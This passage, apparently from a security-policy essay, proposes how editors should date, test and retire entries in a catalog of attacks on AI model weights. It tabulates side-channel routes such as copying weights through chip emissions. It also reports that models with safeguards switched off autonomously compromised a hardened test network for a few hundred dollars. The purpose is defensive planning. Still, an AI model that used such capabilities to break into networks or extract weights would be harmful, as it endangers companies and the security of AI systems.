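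Editors can't rely on a stream of incidents to correct a hypothesized entry, so they have to plan its corrections in advance. Each entry should include its best evidence with a date, the next review date, the defense that would block the attack, and a test whose result would raise or lower the entry's standing. Without a test that could weaken it, an entry will stay on the list forever. This requirement applies Herley's suggestion about protections to attacks.

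Here is how two of the side-channel routes might look:

| | Copying a leading model's weights through chip emissions | Stealing a server's attestation keys with a device on its memory |
|---|---|---|
| Best evidence | 2026: the correct value ranked first for one weight out of three, with seven neighboring weights known | 2026: researchers took a key from a current Intel processor and forged reports with it |
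| Would raise the entry | Recovery of a whole layer of a language model from a data center chip, with no weights known in advance | A confirmed attack on a real customer |
| Would lower it | Repeated failure by a well-funded team with free access to the chip | Repeated failure by testers to install the device in a guarded data center unnoticed |
| Would retire it | Tests showing that shielding or a new chip design removes the signal | Servers that resist both this attack and tampering with memory writes |
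| Next review | In one year, or when a new generation of chips appears | In six months, or when a manufacturer changes its memory encryption |

The two attacks need different tests because they are uncertain in different ways. Nobody has shown that the emissions attack works on a large model, so the best next test is in a laboratory. Key theft already works in a laboratory, but we don't know whether an attacker could get near the right machine.

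Editors should be careful about retiring entries, because a defense closes a route only on the systems that have it, and companies may run older servers for years. A defense can also stop one method while others still work. OpenAI changed its service after researchers recovered the last layer of two of its models. That change was a good reason to lower the score for that method on that service, but not to drop model extraction from the list. Editors should archive retired entries with the date and the reason, so that they can restore one if the defense fails.

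RAND could do much of this and keep its fixed reports by publishing a short annual supplement. For each vector whose evidence had changed, the supplement would list any new incidents, failed tests and revised scores. It would also be the right place to explain what happened to the entries that disappeared between 2024 and 2026.

### How AI systems that find attacks change the timetable

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) describes tests of two OpenAI models on a simulated company network that was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models did original security research and compromised the network without help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

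The test was easier than a real attack because the institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

Finding a flaw, understanding it and writing an exploit normally takes an attacker time and skilled people. These models did all three within a single run. This removes one of the main reasons to expect a long delay before criminals turn new ideas into attacks, although it doesn't measure how long they will take.

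It also weakens the assumptions behind RAND's scores. Even the weakest class, OC1, can easily afford a $168 run, and the model supplies the expertise that amateurs lack. An amateur would still need access to such a model without its safeguards. If that becomes easy, many of the low scores for amateurs on digital attacks will be wrong. The scores for bribery and armed break-ins would change much less.

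The evidence from real attacks is more mixed so far. Anthropic gave the campaign it disrupted in November 2025 its maximum risk score of 100, yet the attackers used only about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do. They stood out because an AI agent linked the stages of the attack. Such a campaign would require little change to a catalog of techniques, but it would require updating a list of which attackers can carry out which attacks.

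An annual review is too slow for entries of this kind. An editor who checked the scores in March 2026 and planned the next check for March 2027 would have missed the whole change from the weak network to the hardened one. For attacks on software and AI systems, a review every three months seems reasonable, with an extra one whenever a new model clearly outperforms the last on tests like the institute's. An annual review is probably enough for planted employees, break-ins and other routes that depend mainly on people and buildings. These intervals are judgments, since nobody has measured how quickly feasibility scores go out of date.

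Faster research also changes the lead-time example. The company that started building after a demonstration in January 2028 had two years before the first attack. If attackers needed only three months to turn the demonstration into a working attack, the first attack would come in April 2028, and the company would be exposed for three years and nine months instead of two years. For protections that take years to build, a demonstration may then come too late to be the signal to start, and the cheap planning steps should begin earlier.

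The same systems make it cheaper to check the entries on a hypothesized list. For a few hundred dollars a run, a company can repeat a digital test on an isolated copy of its own network whenever a new model appears, and record the date and result in the entry. A successful attack shows that the route is open, but a failed one moves the entry down the list only until the next model appears, so the entry should also include an early date for the next attempt.
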